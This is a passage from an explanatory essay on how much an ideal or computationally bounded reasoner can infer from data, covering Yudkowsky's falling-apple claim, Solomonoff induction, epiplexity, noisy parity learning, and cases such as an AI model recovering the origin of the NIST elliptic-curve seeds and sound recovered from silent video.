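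The predictions of different theories of gravity for the apple's fall differ by far less than the camera's error. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so a metre of extra height reduces it by about 3 parts in 10 million. The corrections from general relativity are about GM/(Rc²), or 7 parts in 10 billion, where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light.

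| Effect | Share of g | Change in the measured 11 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to whole pixels | 6.5% | 0.7 pixels |
| Air resistance at 1 metre per second | about 0.1% | 0.01 pixels |
| One metre of extra height | 0.00003% | 0.000003 pixels |
| General relativity | 0.00000007% | 0.000000008 pixels |

Reducing the random error to the size of the height effect would take about 40 billion clips. Air resistance is about 3,000 times larger than that effect and changes as the apple falls. The relativistic correction is even harder to detect, because a slightly heavier Earth would have the same effect on the apple. Even if the reasoner knew the Earth's mass exactly, three frames would provide only about 10⁻¹⁶ bits of evidence for distinguishing general relativity from Newton's theory. Raising the probability of general relativity relative to Newton's theory from one in a thousand to 99% would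 take 17 bits, or about 200 quadrillion clips.

This rules out the strong reading of Yudkowsky's claim, in which the superintelligence becomes fairly confident of general relativity. The weak reading requires only that the theory become worth considering. The apple's motion favours general relativity over theories in which apples float, but it equally favours every other theory that gives the same downward acceleration. Neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory predicts 11 pixels without the Earth's mass and size, so each gains fewer than five bits. If general relativity had a negligible probability before, the fall alone won't make it worth considering.

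### titotal's objections

titotal rejects the strong version on several grounds, starting with two apples that fall side by side. They accelerate equally and don't visibly approach each other, which he thinks would look like evidence against Newton to anyone who didn't know about the Earth. For apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the attraction is

F = Gm²/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

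He gives the acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s², but dividing the force by 0.1 kg gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, more than ten times as much. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not the five days he calculates. His point that the attraction is invisible still holds, because by his own estimate a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the force of the attraction.

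But the lack of visible attraction is hardly evidence against Newton's theory. Gravity would have to be more than ten billion times stronger for three frames to show any attraction, so seeing none only counts against theories that predict a force at least that strong.

His next objection is that many other theories fit. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. He is right that the frames can't separate these theories. But the spaceship is an awkward example for him, because the equivalence between gravity and acceleration is one of the ideas behind general relativity. A reasoner who considered the spaceship theory, and saw that apples of different masses fall at the same rate, would have a starting point for general relativity but no evidence that it was right.

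To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner must also assume an unseen object 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. titotal considers this a serious offence against Ockham's razor. A reader replied that nobody would expect the universe to end at the edge of the frame. Hutter (2009) gives a more general answer in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. He measures a theory's complexity by the length of its description, not by the size of the things it describes, and writing down the mass of a huge planet takes only a slightly longer number than writing down the mass of a small one.

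But including a planet makes the description longer without changing its predictions for these frames. If Newton's law with a planet takes 100 more bits to describe than a constant downward pull, its odds against the constant pull are one to 2¹⁰⁰ both before and after the reasoner sees the frames.

The reasoner would also need a reason to choose an inverse-square law over, say, an inverse-cube law. One reader pointed out that an influence spreading evenly through three-dimensional space thins out over a sphere, whose area grows with the square of the distance. titotal replied that this makes the law worth considering, but that the three frames don't show the force changing with distance.

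### What else is in the picture

Many replies to this critique rely on information in the frames other than the apple's motion. A real frame contains shadows, reflections, lens distortions and surface texture. A reasoner could plausibly use these to work out that the apple is a solid object, where the light comes from and roughly how the lens bends it, but none of this distinguishes one theory of gravity from another.

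Colour seems more promising, because the spectrum of light can reveal a material's composition and a light source's temperature. But a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, and many different spectra produce the same three. A commenter on *That Alien Message* suggested recovering some of the lost detail from lens flares, which can spread light like a crude prism. An ordinary camera's noise would probably still hide the fine spectral lines that identify chemical elements.

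The same commenter sketched a route from such clues to general relativity. Light might lead the reasoner to electromagnetism and then to special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time without gravity. Asking why atoms don't collapse might lead to quantum theory. Special relativity and quantum theory together allow only certain kinds of force-carrying particle, and the kind that suits gravity leads to equations like those of general relativity.

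This is the best of the proposed routes because it doesn't require detecting the tiny relativistic effect on the apple. But the commenter already knew its conclusion, and admitted that the materials and the constants of nature would be hard to work out. The frames also provide no direct evidence about the speed of light, because light crosses a three-metre room in ten billionths of a second, about a three-millionth of the time between frames.

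Yudkowsky's bent blade of grass has a different problem. For a thin blade that grows out sideways and droops slightly under its own weight, the standard formula for a beam gives

droop at the tip = 3ρgL⁴ / (2Et²)

where ρ is the density of the grass, L its length, t its thickness and E its stiffness. The picture may show the length, the thickness and the droop, but these determine only the ratio ρg/E. Grass that was twice as stiff would look the same on a planet with twice the gravity. titotal makes this point without the formula, noting that a reasoner wouldn't know the density of the grass or what holds it up.

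### Pictures of apples that never existed

titotal illustrates his critique with a picture of an apple and another of grass, and asks readers to think about how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from them. He later reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. An AI would have to consider that its own world might be a simulation too, and he argues that nobody who wanted to simulate a falling apple would bother to include general relativity.

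Solid matter depends on quantum mechanics, so a real apple is evidence for something like it. A picture of an apple is weaker evidence, because a graphics program can draw one without simulating atoms.

Several readers answered the suggestion that fake pictures contain no information about real physics by saying that somebody must have made them. The artists used real objects as models for the apple's shape and the way its water drops bend light, so the pictures contain indirect information about the artists' world. A reasoner could ask which kinds of universe produce beings who make images of fruit. This answer is fair, but it replaces measurement with speculation about unseen artists, who can draw whatever motion looks right.

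### Can anyone decode a raw frame?

So far the reasoner has been looking at pictures, but a webcam sends a computer a string of bits. titotal grants for the sake of argument that an AI could turn those bits into an image. LessWrong users argued at length in 2022 about whether an AI could do this.

One side described a procedure for uncompressed images, much like the one people use on the first grid in Yudkowsky's story. The data nearly repeat every three numbers, which suggests three colour channels. A 640 by 480 frame has 307,200 pixels, and only 78 row widths divide that number exactly. The decoder can try them all and keep the one that makes vertically adjacent pixels most similar.

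A sceptic objected that the decoder wouldn't know how many bits belong to each pixel, or how they are divided among the channels. There are 1,953 ways to divide 64 bits among three channels, 39,711 among four and nearly 600,000 among five. An ordinary computer can test 600,000 layouts, and specifying one takes only about 19 bits, so this growth is a much smaller obstacle than he thought. He also pointed out, correctly, that an image and its mirror image score equally well. This doesn't matter here, because Newton's and Einstein's laws of gravity are the same in a mirror.

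His objection about compressed files is stronger. Compression removes the repetition that the procedure relies on, and most video is compressed. *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (2024) supports him, arguing that a message with no redundancy left looks random to a receiver who doesn't know the code. Even instructions for unpacking it would help only a receiver who could already read them.

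Some evidence from raw images supports the other side. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (Zenil, Adams and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates on image data a method like the one Hutson describes for finding a message's dimensions without knowing its encoding. The makers of an AI would probably give it raw colour values anyway, since they want it to understand the picture. An ideal reasoner could even break ordinary encryption, because it could try every key and a 256-bit key is short compared with a frame.

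The sceptic also distinguished structure from meaning. A decoder may find a grid with three numbers in each cell without learning that the numbers measure light. His opponent replied that the decoder could then try to describe the images as three-dimensional scenes, since a program that traces light rays and draws simple shapes needs only a few dozen lines of code. A lit sphere may explain the apple's shading more briefly than a flat disc with every shade listed separately. Another critic thought only someone who already knew about three dimensions would try this. This objection is serious for a bounded reasoner, but an ideal one considers every program, including those that draw spheres.

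### Is a short theory easy to find?

The most ambitious defence of the claim relies on the same idea. One reader guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to write down, while an image can contain megabytes, so a reasoner that tried the shortest theories first would reach general relativity early.

Hutter estimates that the standard model of particle physics together with gravity would fit into an ordinary program of about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest possible program might be a tenth as long. This rough estimate makes a kilobyte for general relativity alone plausible, though nobody has measured it.

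"Early" is misleading, however, because there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible programs of 8,000 bits. Even if the theory took only 500 bits, as Yudkowsky believes according to another reader, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. No physical computer could go through them all. Even a short program can also take a long time to run. The organiser of *Challenge*, the harder follow-up to the LessWrong decoding contest, wrote one that took nearly ten minutes on his laptop. A reasoner with unlimited computing power wouldn't have these problems, but it would already have every theory on its list before it saw the first frame.

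Readers also disagreed about whether Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's. Einstein's central equation is very short for someone who already has the mathematics of curved space, and one reader suggested that a superintelligence might find it as natural as Newton's law. titotal thought Newton's law was plainly shorter, and added that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory, just a constant downward pull.

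The programmer is confusing a program's length with its running time, and Solomonoff induction penalises only length. Still, a hypothesis has to produce predictions, so its length includes the code needed to solve its equations. The mathematics of curved space also adds to the length unless the reasoner already has it. The comparison therefore depends on the language the reasoner starts with, and three frames of an apple can't settle it.

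### The laws and the camera

Assuming a constant pull lets a reasoner predict how the apple moves, but not what the image looks like. To predict the webcam's file from general physics, a hypothesis must also specify where in the universe the camera is, which way it points and how it turns light into numbers. AI researchers use the term "bridge rules" for the parts of a hypothesis that connect the world it describes to the reasoner's observations.

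Hutter includes them explicitly. One program, q, generates the universe, and another, s, extracts what an observer sees, for which he uses a video camera as his example. Among theories that reproduce the observations, he selects the one with the smallest

length(q) + length(s)

He includes s because absurd theories would otherwise rank highest. A very short program can write out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on forever, and a complete record of our universe appears somewhere in its output. But specifying where it appears takes as many bits as the record itself, so this theory has a very short q and a very long s.

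He estimates that, in ordinary physics, specifying a location takes very few bits. It takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the Earth, and 33 to pick out one person. The program doesn't need a separate blueprint of the camera, because the laws of physics eventually produce people who build cameras. On this view, the bridge could be much shorter than the laws.

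But his sum of 111 bits leaves out random events. If chance helped determine which species evolved and what this apple looks like, the hypothesis has to specify the outcomes or assign them probabilities. So some readers thought the bridge rules would be far longer than the laws, and the reader who had guessed a kilobyte for general relativity allowed a megabyte for the bridge rules. Another expected an ideal reasoner to prefer more complicated laws with simpler bridge rules. For example, it might conclude that the world really is a grid of coloured cells.

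Whether three frames are enough depends heavily on the length of the bridge. Chernov and colleagues' estimate for interesting pictures implies that three frames have a combined complexity of at most about 2.2 million bits. A hypothesis with a megabyte of bridge, which is 8 million bits, would be longer than a plain listing of the frames, so the frames couldn't justify it. If the bridge were only a few hundred bits, even one frame might be enough for the laws to save more bits than they take to state, since they would help to predict daylight, fruit and webcams. Nobody has calculated which length is closer to the truth. The reader who proposed the megabyte also thought that a gigabyte of video might be needed, which is about 36 seconds of uncompressed footage at 640 by 480 pixels.

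A reasoner that is part of the world must also connect its own computations with physical events. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, represents itself as separate from its environment, so even in theory it is a poor model of a machine that has to locate itself in the world it observes. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to define the supposed failures of this approach precisely and prove that they occur, focusing on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

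### Which reading survives?

Even an ideal reasoner could not establish general relativity from three frames of a falling apple. The frames provide at most a tiny fraction of a bit of evidence to distinguish it from rival theories, so any confidence in it would have to come from the prior.

A version of the weak reading holds for an ideal reasoner if the bridge is short and general relativity is not much longer than its rivals in the reasoner's starting language. The complete image could then raise the probability of worlds with physics like ours, and so of general relativity. If general relativity were ten bits longer than the leading theory of gravity, it would end up about a thousand times less probable, which might count as "under direct consideration", but if it were 500 bits longer, its probability would remain negligible. The fall itself would contribute at most a few bits of evidence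 for or against general relativity, so a photograph of an apple on a table might do almost as well.

Yudkowsky made his claim about a superintelligence, which would have finite computing power and couldn't simulate every possible universe to find the ones with webcams. If it invented general relativity by exploring mathematics instead, it wouldn't need the three frames of the apple to do so.

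## How much can a reasoner with limited computing power extract?

Even when data determine an answer completely, there may be no feasible way to work it out. A superintelligence would have this problem, but an ideal reasoner doesn't, because it tries every hypothesis.

### Answers that nobody can compute

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks like coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of JAX, a machine learning library whose generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

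Suppose the seed has 256 bits and an observer knows the program but not the seed. An ideal reasoner can run the program on all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and keep those that reproduce the output so far. A wrong seed matches n bits of output with probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so after 276 bits the chance that any wrong seed is left is only about one in a million. From then on, the reasoner predicts every bit correctly.

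A bounded reasoner who tried every seed would have to test about 10⁷⁷ of them. A billion computers that each tested a billion seeds per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. There might be a faster method, but cryptographers assume that there isn't. By definition, the output of a secure generator passes every statistical test that runs in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to saying that no polynomial-time method can guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. More output doesn't help a bounded reasoner, although the first 276 bits are enough for an ideal one.

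Such generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist. The seed must also be unpredictable. If someone sets it from a clock that counts seconds, there are only about 32 million possible seeds per year, and a laptop can try them all.

Learning parity with noise is a hard problem with a much simpler rule than a generator, in which someone has scrambled the data on purpose. There is a secret string of bits, and each observation consists of a random string of the same length and a one-bit answer. The correct answer is 1 if the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. For example, 1011 and 1101 both have a 1 in the first and last places, so the correct answer is 0. Some of the answers given, say one in ten, are wrong. *Quantum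 approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) describes the task as solving a set of linear equations, each true only with a certain probability.

If every answer were right, ordinary algebra would find a 1,000-bit secret from little more than 1,000 observations, in about a billion steps. With one answer in ten wrong, each answer provides at most 0.531 bits, as in the search with unreliable answers, so even an ideal reasoner needs nearly 1,900 observations. It doesn't need many more. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) notes that the number required grows only in proportion to the length of the secret.

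The errors make the task hard for a bounded reasoner because there is no way to tell that a guess is nearly right. A guess with 999 correct bits predicts the answers no better than a coin, since the one wrong bit changes the answer for half of all strings. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster method than trying every secret, which they describe in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. They add up pairs of observations whose strings agree on a block of bits, so that the block cancels out, and repeat this until very little of the secret is left in each equation. But each addition also makes the answers less reliable, so they need a huge supply of observations. For a secret of n bits, both the observations and the steps number about

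2^(c × n / log n)

where c is a constant. If c were one, a secret of 1,000 bits would take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, of each. A later method, which *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) uses, needs only slightly more than n observations but takes even longer. A bounded reasoner can therefore save computing time by collecting far more data than an ideal reasoner would need.

Limited memory also restricts what a learner can extract. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that a learner needs exponentially many observations, even error-free ones, if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the secret's length.

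Nobody has proved that noisy parity has no efficient solution, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still has to assume that it has none. There is a proof that methods using only averages over the data can't solve noisy parity efficiently, but Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method isn't limited to averages. These examples also don't show that the laws of physics are similarly hard to find, since physicists have found many of them.

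### Structure and apparent randomness

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity don't account for this difficulty. A million pseudorandom bits generated from a 256-bit seed have an entropy of just 256 bits, but without the seed, a reasoner with limited computing power can't distinguish them from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues therefore introduce epiplexity, which measures the structure that a reasoner with a given amount of computing power can learn from data.

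They consider every program P that gives a probability to each possible dataset X and runs within a time limit T. From these they choose the program P* that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ (1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the theory in bits, and the second is the surprise that remains when someone uses the theory to predict the data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the surprise that remains under P* is their time-bounded entropy.

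For example, suppose one program has 500 bits and leaves 9,000 bits of surprise, while another has 2,000 bits and leaves 6,000. The second has the smaller total, 8,000 bits rather than 9,500, so the epiplexity is 2,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 6,000. If the second program exceeds the time limit, the epiplexity is only 500 bits, and 9,000 bits look random.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because "every bit is a coin toss" is a very short theory that nobody can improve on. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator looks almost the same as coin tosses to any reasoner limited to polynomial time. A repeating pattern such as 010101… has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity.

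Nobody can search through all programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the loss curve, which tracks how badly a network predicts new data as training goes on. They add up how far the loss at each point exceeds its final level. If the excess averages 0.2 bits per word over a billion words, the network has learned about 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. The total is large only when the loss falls gradually over a long period of training. It is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls almost at once.

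Finzi and colleagues admit that this method is rough. They also use a stricter one, which trains a second network on data that the first generates and counts the bits needed to guide the second. The stricter method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

Measured with the stricter method, text had more epiplexity than chess games or small pictures. The pictures contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it, mainly the exact values of pixels, was random to the networks. A bounded learner may likewise find much less structure in the webcam's video than its size suggests.

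### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues apply these measures to three principles of information theory that seem to conflict with experience in machine learning.

According to one principle, a deterministic process can't create information. One test of this trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells in a cellular automaton after 48 steps, given its starting state. An ideal reasoner who knows the rule has no uncertainty about the result. The programs for the three rules tested are almost equally short and take the same time to run, but the models' performance differed. Under rule 15, which produces simple data, the models soon predicted almost perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so its output was effectively random for them. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of noise and learnable patterns, they improved slowly throughout training and learned a lot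 of structure.

Two pieces of data contain the same total information in either order, but the order can matter a great deal to a reasoner with limited computing power. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. In an experiment with chess games, some models were trained on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and with enough computing power the models that did so learned more structure. After further training, both kinds solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it.

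Predicting data can require skills that the process that produced them never used. This counts against the last principle, that a model trained to predict data can at best match that process. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, while the reader has to infer the culprit from the clues. To study this, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells from a model predicting four steps of rule 30. The computing power the model needed to make the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, which suggests that it was trying every combination of their values.

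A bounded reasoner may even need a more complicated theory than an ideal reasoner would. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide in regular ways. With little computing power, models did better if they predicted the final state directly, probably by learning about these patterns and their collisions. Above a certain amount of computing power, models that calculated the intermediate states suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. These models had probably learned the short rule and had enough computing power to apply it step by step.

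Finzi and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of nature. A short program that simulated basic physics might account for ordinary text and pictures, but no physical machine could run it for long enough. A reasoner with limited computing power therefore needs concepts such as fruit, wind and wood to understand a falling apple, even if the fundamental laws imply all of them.

### Knowledge without new data

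AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. The rules of chess and the learning method fit into a small program, but the trained network takes up megabytes. By the standards of ordinary information theory, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine the best move in every position. An ideal reasoner would know that move as soon as it knew the rules. Reasoners with limited computing power gained knowledge they could use from the computation, as they do when a person or an AI system proves a new theorem from old axioms.

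AlphaZero could discover through self-play which openings are strong, because the rules of chess determine that, but no amount of self-play would reveal which openings a particular grandmaster prefers. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what processing can reveal about something outside the data.

Self-play also works because the rules determine who has won. Zenil and colleagues argue that nothing makes a model improve if it only learns to imitate its own output, and that improvement requires an independent test of which changes are better. A program can run that test in chess and mathematics, but the data at hand may not be enough to show which changes to a theory about the world are better.

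### From the ideal to the feasible

In 1973 the Soviet computer scientist Leonid Levin published a general method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, and checks whatever they produce. If some program of ℓ bits can find and check a solution in t steps, Levin's universal search finds one within about

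2^ℓ × t

steps. The factor 2^ℓ stays the same however large the problem becomes, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant. But the constant is enormous. It is about a million for a program of 20 bits and about 10²⁴⁰⁸ for the kilobyte of physics in the webcam example.

The search also favours fast programs, not just short ones. Finding a 30-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps takes 2⁷⁰ steps, while finding a 50-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps takes only 2⁶⁰. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber built a similar preference into the speed prior, which gives more weight to programs that are both short and fast. Unlike Solomonoff's mixture, the speed prior is computable, so by Putnam's argument it never learns some computable patterns.

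Another approach is to do most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network on many sources of data until it can adapt quickly to a new one. A network trained to minimise its average surprise does best by predicting as a Bayesian mixture of those sources would, weighting each by how often it appears in training. Programs generated by random coin tosses appear with exactly the weights that Solomonoff induction needs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used this fact to train networks on the output of random programs. The programs were in a language with seven instructions, and the researchers stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output.

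Larger networks predicted better, and they beat a rough benchmark that Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated from the programs themselves, which the networks never saw. The exact mixture is known for a simpler family of sources, and the largest Transformer matched it after training on that family. Transformers trained on random programs also improved slightly at other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

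But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as in training, the Transformers did badly. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests this was because they had never had to mark a symbol's position beyond 256 in training.

The number of possible programs is a more basic limit. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. If the programs had been chosen by fair coin tosses, a given 40-bit program would have had about a 1 in 17,000 chance of appearing. Grau-Moya and colleagues made interesting programs more likely, but no training set can include more than a tiny fraction of the long ones. A network has to handle the rest using what it learned from other programs.

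### Small average errors and rare worlds

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (October 2026), Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng worked out how much of Solomonoff's guarantee applies to a predictor that approximates the ideal mixture. They use η for the extra surprise, in bits, that such a predictor accumulates over a whole sequence, averaged over data drawn from the mixture. Training a network on random programs is an attempt to make η small.

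The ideal mixture's total squared error in a world of complexity K is at most of order K. For the approximate predictor, Li and Teng prove a limit of order

K + η × 2ᴷ

They also prove that this can't be improved in general. For any η above zero, there are infinitely many worlds in which some predictor with that η does this badly. Their construction uses a rare prefix, an opening stretch of data to which the mixture gives a very low probability.

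1. Choose a world whose data begin with such an opening, with a probability of, say, 2⁻⁴⁰ under the mixture.
2. Copy the mixture's predictions for all data that begin in any other way.
3. After the rare opening, give both values of the next bit a probability of one half, and go on doing so for N bits as long as the data continue as they would in that world.

Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of surprise, and only when the opening occurs, which has probability 2⁻⁴⁰ under the mixture. N altered predictions therefore add at most N × 2⁻⁴⁰ bits to the average. If η is 0.001 bits, N can be over a billion. The opening always occurs in the chosen world, so the predictor guesses blindly a billion times there, while the ideal reasoner would make at most about 40 mistakes.

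| Probability of the opening | Blind guesses possible with η = 0.001 | Approximate limit on the ideal reasoner's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 10 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 1,048 | 20 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1.1 billion | 40 |
| 2⁻⁶⁰ | 1.2 quadrillion | 60 |

These failures hardly affect the average error, so a predictor can do almost perfectly on average and still be useless in a particular world. If that world's prior probability is also about 2⁻⁴⁰, its billion errors add only about η/2 to the average over all worlds. Li and Teng prove that the average excess error is never more than 0.69 η.

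The proof uses a predictor designed to fail, which ordinary training doesn't aim to produce. A network that has learned general methods in common worlds may well apply them successfully in rare ones, but low average loss doesn't show that it will. A system trained on data from our universe could come within a thousandth of a bit of the ideal and still poorly predict the first frames from a universe with different physics.

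Li and Teng also show that if no world is more than C times as probable in a test as it was in training, the average excess error is at most of order log C + Cη. So if people make a rare family of worlds 1% of the training data, the η term for that family is only about 100 times as large, however rare the family was originally. People can add worlds in this way to prepare for unusual problems they anticipate, but not for a kind of physics that nobody has thought of. Even switching to another universal computer can multiply the η term by 4ᶜ, where c is the largest change that the switch makes to the length of any hypothesis. For a change of 1,000 bits, that factor is about 10⁶⁰².

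A system can also give a little weight to a second predictor, such as one that searches for short programs that fit the data. In an unfamiliar world, this would limit the damage from the first predictor's errors if the search found a good theory in a feasible time. Levin's method can find one that quickly only when the program is very short.

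## Do existing data hold more than people have found in them?

A public US standard contained ten long numbers that help to secure web traffic. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied them without justification, and for a quarter of a century nobody could explain where they came from. In October 2026, an AI model found the short program that generated most of them by studying the numbers themselves, which anyone could have done since 2000.

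### The seeds of the elliptic curves

Cryptographers call the numbers seeds. Each has 160 bits and helps to define an elliptic curve, an equation such as

y² = x³ − 3x + b

in which all arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. Computers use points on these curves to sign messages and set up encrypted connections. A hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse, turns the seed into the coefficient b. Some people feared that the NSA had tried one seed after another until it found a curve with a weakness that nobody else knew about.

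The most popular explanation was more innocent. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who generated the seeds, remembered hashing a phrase like "Jerry deserves a raise" and then forgetting the exact words. In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered password crackers a reward for finding the phrase, but warned that the second-hand recollections might be wrong. They were wrong, and Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had initialised from the computer's clock.

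This generator is part of the standard library of the programming language C. It keeps a 48-bit number, its state, and updates it by the rule

new state = (25,214,903,917 × old state + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

The output looks random at a glance, but this is not one of the secure pseudorandom generators that defeat every feasible test.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how a Claude model wrote a program that compared 34 combinations of 1990s generators with the published seeds. The first clue was that in four of the ten seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, as it would be if each block came from a C function that returns only 31 bits. A random seed has five blocks, so it has a 1 in 32 chance of showing this pattern. The chance that at least four of the ten would show it by accident is 1 in 5,810, according to Infobae. With 34 combinations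 to try, a coincidence that unlikely might turn up about once in 170 such searches. The clue made the generator worth investigating but wasn't enough to prove that it had produced the seeds.

The rest of the bits could. For the four seeds with the pattern, the calculation goes like this.

1. The first block reveals 31 of the state's 48 bits. The other 17 can take 131,072 values, and a laptop can try them all almost instantly.
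2. Each candidate state implies a definite second block. A wrong state would match it only about once in two billion times, so the right one is already practically certain, with three blocks left to confirm it.
3. The rule also works in reverse, so the model could run the generator back to its starting state, which contains the number that the programmer supplied.

The seeds of the other curves were harder to reproduce because the program had kept only one byte from each output. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that the model recovered the state from these bytes using the LLL algorithm, which finds small whole-number solutions to systems of equations. The model then reproduced all 160 bits of each seed.

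In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) rewrote the procedure himself and got the same seeds. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the program's 1,842nd candidate. Most of the earlier candidates had failed to produce a valid curve.

A seed of only 160 bits can settle the question because the theory has so little freedom to fit it.

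| | Bits |
|---|---|
| One published seed | 160 |
| Choosing any second in 1997 or 1998 as the start | 26 |
| Choosing any of the first 8,192 candidates | 13 |
| Evidence for the theory over coin tosses | 121 |

The chance that a random seed would match any of these start times and positions is about 1 in 10³⁶. A second seed from the same start time adds another 147 bits of evidence, because matching it uses only 13 bits of freedom. The forgotten-phrase explanation predicted the seeds no better than coin tosses, because someone who can't guess the phrase has no reason to expect one hash over another.

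The same arithmetic bears on the fear that the curves have a hidden weakness. Valsorda discusses a technique that could have reached a hypothetical class of weak curves given 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. Even if the NSA had freely picked which second to use and then chosen among the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had barely 30 bits, or about a trillion times fewer choices than 70 bits would allow. A free choice among 34 generators would add only five more bits. Two details remain unexplained. The procedure accepts roughly twice as many seeds as the NSA published, and news.at notes that the seed of one curve, B-163, still doesn't fit, but neither gap makes the exact matches more likely to be luck.

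The solution required no new data and no mathematics unknown in 2000. People had looked in the wrong place because they relied too heavily on a sincere but mistaken memory. The model, however, received no hint about the phrase, according to news.at.

In the 2022 LessWrong contest, readers likewise recovered the exact rule behind an unlabelled binary file. They could not have recovered the original program, since many different programs print the same file, or anything about its author's purpose. They also relied on prior knowledge for their first step, which was to recognise that the file stored each number in 64 bits (one for the sign, 11 for the scale and 52 for the digits), as their own computers did. The seeds and the contest file were also free of noise, unlike any recording of the physical world.

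### Sound from silent video

Physical recordings can contain far more information than they appear to. In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) filmed everyday objects while sound played nearby and recovered the sound from the video alone. In one experiment, they reconstructed intelligible speech from video of a crisp packet filmed through soundproof glass from about 4.5 metres away.

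Sound waves made the packet vibrate by much less than a pixel. If an edge between a dark and a bright area spans 200 levels of brightness and moves by a hundredth of a pixel, the brightness of a pixel on it changes by about two levels, which camera noise can easily hide. But the packet has many edges, and combining 10,000 such pixels reduces the random error a hundredfold, so all the pixels together contain a usable recording even though no single one does.

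The camera also has to take readings quickly enough. Davis and colleagues mostly used high-speed cameras that took thousands of frames a second. At 60 frames a second, a camera that exposes each whole frame at once can track vibrations only up to 30 per second, below the range of a human voice. But many ordinary cameras expose a frame one row at a time, so 720 rows give up to 43,200 readings a second. Davis and colleagues used these readings to recover some sound from ordinary video, though less clearly than with high-speed cameras. Row-by-row exposure also makes moving objects look slanted, and an engineer who saw that distortion only as a fault would have discarded the information.

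This method required people who understood how sound moves objects and how the camera's timing works, but not a large collection of examples. It can't recover sound that didn't move anything enough to affect the sensor.

### Sex, age and race in medical images

Neural networks trained on examples have found patterns in medical images that doctors had not noticed. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen man got a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

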